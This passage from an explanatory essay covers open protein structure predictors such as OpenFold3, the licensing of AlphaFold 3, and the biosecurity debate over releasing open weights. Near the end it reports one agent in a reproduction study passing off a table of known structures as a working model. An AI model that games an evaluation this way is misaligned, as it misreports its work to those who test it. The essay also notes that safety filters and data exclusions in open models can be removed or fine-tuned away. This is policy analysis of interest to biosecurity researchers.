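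The restriction protected Isomorphic less than it might have, because by the end of 2024 companies could use Boltz-1 or Protenix instead of AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic kept some advantage, since AlphaFold 3 still led on antibodies and the company had the expertise of the people who built it. Academics who used DeepMind's weights still had to follow the non-commercial terms long after drug companies had open alternatives.

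OpenFold also offers a way to avoid the dispute. If academics and drug companies can pay for an equivalent model themselves, they don't need to show that DeepMind owes them one.

### Late arrival and dependence on drug companies

This answer is weaker if the equivalent arrives too late. AlQuraishi's group was already working on a replica, OpenFold3, in June 2024, but released a preview about a year after Chai-1 and Boltz-1 came out. Boltz-2 had also been available since June 2025, and several scientists who spoke to Understanding AI praised it, so OpenFold3 made little difference to a biologist who only needed an open model.

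It matters more to people who want to develop models. They now have a dataset that cost millions of dollars to compute, maintained by a project with no product of its own to sell. Lukas Jarosch, a doctoral student on the team, told Understanding AI that OpenFold was "very committed to long-term open source". He is an insider, but the release of the data in March 2026 supports his claim so far.

Another risk of depending on drug companies is that they will steer the research. They have votes, and little reason to use them to support a simulated cell that might take decades. The consortium has made antibodies a major priority for 2026. That could reflect the companies' interests, since many drugs are antibodies, but the model is also weakest on antibodies, so an academic might well have chosen the same goal. A harder test of the consortium's independence would be whether it pursues a question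 that interests biologists but has no use in drug development.

University researchers can have commercial motives too. Claus Wilke, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Understanding AI that researchers who study how proteins bind potential drugs have never really released their code, because they hoped to make money from it. He said this had held the area back "for decades". A consortium whose members agree in advance to publish may work better than letting each professor decide.

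The most awkward case for OpenFold is a version of OpenFold3 that only the companies contributing data will be able to use. Apheris, an OpenFold member, is fine-tuning the model through federated training, in which each company keeps its data on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. According to Understanding AI, the industry privately holds hundreds of thousands of measured structures, which may be more than the public archive contains. If training on them greatly improves the model, academics could again be left with the second-best version, this time of a model they built.

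The public loses nothing it already had, since the companies were never going to publish those structures and the open model stays open. The Apache licence also allows anyone to make a private version. OpenFold could have chosen a licence that required people to share their modifications, but then drug companies might not have joined. It is uncertain how much better the private version will be. The OpenFold team's earlier experiments suggested that variety in the training data matters more than quantity, and the companies' structures are probably mostly of proteins they want to target with drugs. The gains may therefore be modest for biology in general and large for drug discovery.

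Outsiders with their own data are at a disadvantage for now. According to the README, the team is still working on tools for training on structures from outside the public archive.

### Other ways to pay for open models

Boltz began in a laboratory at MIT and is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. It says it will keep its models open and earn money from services, such as fine-tuning a model on a customer's data. A company can raise money and hire quickly, and Boltz had released two models before OpenFold3's first preview. Understanding AI doubts that Boltz will keep its models open, because it could earn more by charging for them. Whatever the company does, the versions already released under the MIT licence will remain free to use, so the risk is to future ones.

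Philanthropy avoids that conflict. Biohub, a research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released ESMFold2 on 27 May 2026. Biohub (2026) describes it as an open model that predicts the structures of proteins and their complexes with state-of-the-art accuracy and speed. It accompanies ESMC, a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, and an atlas of proteins. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the atlas vastly enlarges the catalogue of known proteins. Meta's researchers built the original ESMFold using parts of OpenFold's code. Biohub doesn't need customers, but its direction depends on its donors, and academics elsewhere have no say in it.

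Wealthy donors can also give computing directly to a university. David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with AlphaFold's creators, received a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Baker called the grant "transformational" (Stiffler, 2026, *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*). In October 2026 the institute and Nvidia released their first jointly developed model, which creates proteins for specific jobs. Such a grant gives academics the means to build models, AlQuraishi's main concern in 2018, but very few laboratories can expect one.

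None of these arrangements makes up for missing data. AlQuraishi warned in 2020 that data on how proteins bind small molecules were poor and scattered, with much of them "behind corporate IP walls". OpenBind, another open project, has started to produce such data. In August 2026 it released OpenBind-0, a fully open-source model, and 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The dataset is tiny compared with the industry's private collections, but any developer can use it to test a model's predictions for drug discovery, including developers at companies that would never publish such data.

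## The dual-use objection: does an open structure model add to biological risk?

OpenFold and its rivals let anyone with suitable hardware run a good structure predictor without asking permission. Some researchers in biosecurity, which is protection against natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats, see a danger in that. Much protein modeling software is dual use, meaning that a model that helps a vaccine designer could, in principle, also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

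The strongest part of the objection is that a developer can't undo an open release. Griffin, Howard and colleagues explain in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences when it launched AlphaFold Server in May 2024. DeepMind could do this because it runs the server. Someone running an open model on their own computer can delete a filter from the code, and the developer can't recall the weights if someone discovers a danger later.

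Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is not a lasting safeguard either. The developers of Evo, an AI model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues report in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, August 2024) that within weeks other scientists had fine-tuned the published weights on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but the episode shows that a determined user can fill such a gap while spending far less than the original developer.

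Releasing training code and data adds to the problem. OpenFold3's licence lets anyone adapt the model and train it on new datasets, which SynBioBeta's *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3* presents as one of its main attractions. AlQuraishi's scientific argument depends on this freedom, because his team learned how AlphaFold 2 generalises by leaving selected data out of the training set. Another group could just as easily add data of its choice, and a developer can't allow the first use while preventing the second.

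### Predicting structures and designing molecules

The risk an open model adds depends on what the model does. Griffin and colleagues stress that AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of a molecule the user already has in mind and is not a biological design tool, which would propose a new one. Anyone can already get many structures from viruses and other pathogens from the Protein Data Bank. People can also learn little from a structure alone about how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people, which are the properties that worry biosecurity researchers most.

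However, AlphaFold 3 "can be considered a protein design tool", according to a forum post introducing the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a 2025 catalogue of developers' statements about such risks.

Both descriptions are partly right, because protein designers routinely use structure predictors. They generate many candidate proteins, predict how each would fold and bind, and make only the most promising. In 2026 Anthropic had its Claude model run open design and structure prediction models together to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets. Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, according to its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). The biologist Claus Wilke, in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026), credits the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, the open structure predictor that scored the designs.

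If Wilke is right, a better predictor led to better design, even though it designed nothing itself. DeepMind's distinction therefore holds for what AlphaFold 3 produces but is less reassuring about what people can do with it. Griffin and colleagues partly concede this by listing the evaluation of whole suites of biotechnologies, instead of single ones, as a challenge for future work.

### What AlQuraishi signed

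AlQuraishi has signed one public statement on these risks, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, also known as the Responsible AI x Biodesign statement. Protein scientists published it in March 2024. It came out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*.

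A copy of the statement lists AlQuraishi among its 186 signatories as of 24 April 2025. It doesn't give individual signing dates, but he probably signed in 2024, since the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports that more than 170 scientists signed that year.

AlQuraishi does not appear to have published anything of his own on biosecurity. In his June 2024 remarks about *Nature*, he complained of a double standard but did not discuss biosecurity. OpenFold does not appear to have published a risk assessment with OpenFold3 either, though one may exist. The signed text is therefore the only good evidence of what he thinks, but it is a compromise among many people, so no single line should be taken to show his personal emphasis.

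The signatories agreed that decisions about release should start from scientific openness. In their view, developers have a duty to assess a system before sharing it widely, and should limit access if they find a "meaningful" risk they can't resolve. Developers should judge the danger "in the context of existing risks", meaning they should look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. The signatories also wrote that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an "unjustified excuse to limit open science".

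This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. That is reasonable for ordinary scientific software, where a mistake can be corrected in the next version. It is harder to justify for weights, because a danger that nobody has identified before release doesn't count against releasing them, and they can't be recalled afterwards. The statement also leaves "meaningful" undefined and lets developers judge their own work.

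OpenFold3 shows how much discretion the commitments leave to signatories. Signatories promised to communicate the risks of their research as well as its benefits, and the statement suggests doing so when publishing new software. A short public assessment would have been an obvious way for AlQuraishi's project to follow that suggestion. Omitting it would not break the agreement, since each signatory may choose how to carry out the commitments. The team may also have examined the risks privately. One of its partners was the Bioresilience Program at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which presumably has some of the relevant expertise. But outsiders cannot check a private assessment, and AlQuraishi has objected to having to rely on developers in this way on questions of accuracy.

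### AlphaFold 3 as a test of the rule

DeepMind published an assessment of AlphaFold 3, so readers can compare the stated risk with the restrictions. Skipper, *Nature*'s editor, had raised biosecurity in the dispute over the missing code. According to GEN, she said the factors the journal considers include "the potential implications for biosecurity and the ethical challenges this presents". She was describing how *Nature* generally makes such decisions, and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was too dangerous to share.

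Griffin and colleagues report that DeepMind concluded AlphaFold 3 could be "safely released" and brought no material increase in risk over other readily available structure prediction tools. During AlphaFold's development, the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields ranging from virology and DNA synthesis to national security. An internal safety council reviewed the assessment of AlphaFold 3. John Jumper, one of the model's senior authors, reportedly told the press that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risks.

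Some of those benefits are to biosecurity itself. Matthew Higgins's group at Oxford used AlphaFold alongside crystallography to work out the full structure of a malaria protein and showed where transmission-blocking antibodies attach to it, which helps vaccine developers. A fair account of marginal risk has to include work like this, which closing the models would slow down.

DeepMind's own findings make biosecurity an unlikely reason for restricting access to the model. Its wish to protect Isomorphic's drug discovery business is much better documented and fits the licence terms. A scheme built for biosecurity would select users mainly by trustworthiness and need, and would have no reason to exclude commercial research as such, although Google's ability to trace a leaked copy does have some security value.

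Griffin and colleagues wrote about a model that the public could reach only through a server, and they may have meant only that kind of release by "safely released". Their statement therefore doesn't show that DeepMind thought a full release would be safe. They didn't separately assess unrestricted weights or training code, name any of the experts, or publish test results. By the developers' own figures, AlphaFold 3 was far better than its rivals at predicting how small molecules bind. That improvement might still add very little risk, but the comparison with available tools needs a fuller explanation of why.

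Another weakness of marginal risk as a standard is that every open release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Several releases could each add little risk but together add a lot, and the standard is always easier for the second developer to meet than for the first. OpenFold3's marginal risk was probably close to zero because Boltz-1 and Protenix had already made similar abilities publicly available. The first team to publish an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3 would have had a harder time making that argument.

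### Proposals for firmer limits

Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2024 that voluntary promises aren't enough to manage this risk. They called the signatories' statement a crucial first step, and two of them, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, had endorsed it as supporters. But developers are under pressure to publish quickly, often lack expertise in biosecurity, and have no standard test to use. Society does not rely on scientists' voluntary ethics alone to protect human research subjects or contain live Ebola virus, and Bloomfield and colleagues saw no reason to treat advanced biological models differently. They wanted governments to require an independent evaluation before release and to favor openness by default when deciding how to respond to the results.

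The requirement would cover only a narrow class of models. These are models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that isn't widely accessible. OpenFold3 seems to fall outside both groups. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, so the 256 that OpenFold used would need about 12 years at full speed to reach the threshold. The measured structures in OpenFold3's training set are public. AlQuraishi could accept this proposal without changing anything he has released so far, though Bloomfield and colleagues would let regulators revise the definition as the technology changes.

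Another option is to control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five tiers by how much they might help a model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority would stay unrestricted. The top tier covers data linking particular changes in potentially pandemic viruses to greater spread, severity or immune evasion, and researchers could work with these data only under close supervision. The rules would apply to newly created data, since restricting data that are already public would achieve little.

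Bloomfield and colleagues draw their evidence from models whose developers left viruses out of the training data. ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, the successor to Evo, both did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on data from those viruses restored some of the lost ability. These results suggest that a lack of data does limit what the models can do. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that their top tiers are meant to protect.

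This is the most attractive of the proposals for someone who shares AlQuraishi's aims, because controlling the data needed to turn a model towards harm leaves less reason to worry about releasing the model. The 2026 paper makes that argument explicitly. But restrictions on the second-lowest tier would be hard to enforce. That tier includes structures of proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, even if a model predicted them, and anyone with an open predictor and a sequence can produce such predictions. The upper tiers are easier to defend because they depend mostly on laboratory measurements.

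The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, has concentrated on access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching controls to a tool's level of risk and verifying that its users have a legitimate purpose. NTI has also built an early screening method for tools that design proteins to bind other proteins. In *Risky Business*, Yassif, Teran and Palmer explain that the method checks the target a user enters against a database of potentially harmful targets, which is easier than judging a new design. They say biological models currently have almost no safeguards of this kind.

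NTI's screening is a proof of concept for design tools, and nobody has shown that it would suit a structure predictor. Many ordinary users, including vaccine developers, want structures of viral proteins, so false alarms could be a serious nuisance. The original objection also applies, because users who download the model can switch off screening that a hosted service could enforce.

### The laboratory barrier

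Many protein scientists reply that software was never the hardest part of making a biological weapon. A 2025 report by the US National Academies took a similar view. According to Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, the report found that AI does not remove the difficulty of physically producing and testing a pathogen, and that good data connecting genetic sequences to traits such as transmissibility are scarce. Rosetta Commons is a community of protein software developers and so has an interest in openness, but it also reports evidence on the other side, such as experiments in which language models helped novices troubleshoot virology protocols on paper. In a separate study, novices using language models did not do significantly better at the physical work than novices using ordinary internet resources.

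The Academies also judged that no available AI tool could design a working new virus from scratch. That judgement has held up less well. In September 2025 researchers posted a preprint describing AI-designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the work has since appeared in *Science*. The model they used is open source. Doni Bloomfield told Scientific American that scientists should be "very cautious" about extending such work to viruses that infect more complex life. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. The study also relied on a genome model, so it is a better argument for scrutinising such models than for closing structure predictors.

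The laboratory barrier depends partly on companies refusing to make dangerous DNA, and researchers have found weaknesses in how those companies screen orders. The 2024 signatories promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, and to help improve the screening. Bloomfield and colleagues support mandatory screening but do not think it is enough.

For structure models, the barrier argument is fairly convincing. A person without laboratory skills can do little harm with an accurate protein structure. A well-equipped state programme could do more, but it could probably also train its own predictor, so keeping AlphaFold 3 closed would not stop it. An open release might make a difference only to people in between, who have real laboratory ability but no other way to build or obtain a model. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many such people there are or how much a structure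 predictor would help them.

### Closing one model among many

However large that group is, one developer can no longer do much about it alone. Boltz-1 needed a quarter of AlphaFold 3's training compute, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. If OpenFold withdrew OpenFold3, its users could switch to Boltz, Protenix or ESMFold2, and copies of OpenFold3 would still circulate.

General coding agents may weaken control further, because they can rebuild some tools from a description. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ReproBAIT*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio. They gave agents without internet access training data, 12 hours on one GPU and either a paper or just its abstract. On ProteinMPNN, which designs sequences to fit a given protein shape, the best agent scored 12.5% higher than the original on the chosen measure. All four agents roughly matched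 a closed-source tool for designing molecules. The average attempt on either tool cost less than $20.

None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates new protein structures. One appeared to succeed but had submitted a table of known structures instead of a working model. The original training code also failed within the 12-hour limit, so lack of time may explain some of the failures. The successes may also overstate what the agents can do, because each score covers only part of what a tool does and the agents may have memorized published code for ProteinMPNN.

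Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself guarantee control. But they did not test a structure predictor, and training one like AlphaFold 3 takes far more computing than they allowed. They also supplied the training data, which in OpenFold's experience is the expensive part. Their results therefore support the case for governing data more than the idea that any model is now easy to copy.

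Agents can also try to predict structures directly. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on proteins from the 2024 round of CASP and barred them from using specialised neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that closely resemble a known structure, but got less than half its score when a search found no such match. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues from separate tests that general models mostly remember structures they have seen.

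If so, agents cannot yet replace a specialised predictor on unfamiliar proteins, and access to one still matters there. In practice, though, an agent can download an open specialised model and run it, as Claude did in Anthropic's design work. This weakens the point in DeepMind's 2024 assessment that narrow biology models require scientific expertise to use effectively. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects agents to call on suites of such tools and explain the results in plain language (Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*). An open predictor could then become useful to more people, including some who intend harm, without any change to the predictor itself.

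Safeguards could be built into the agent. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused to attempt the ReproBAIT tasks. But two agents with openly available weights, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, took part, so refusals by the leading companies' models are only a partial safeguard. They may still do more to reduce risk than closing one structure predictor among several.

A future version of OpenFold could still deserve a different verdict from the current one. OpenFold's planned work on antibodies should mainly benefit medicine, but Bloomfield and colleagues put new data on how antibodies bind proteins from potentially pandemic viruses in their top tier. Public structures give little cause for alarm, but if a member offered unpublished measurements of that kind for training, the rule AlQuraishi signed would require a new assessment before OpenFold released the weights.
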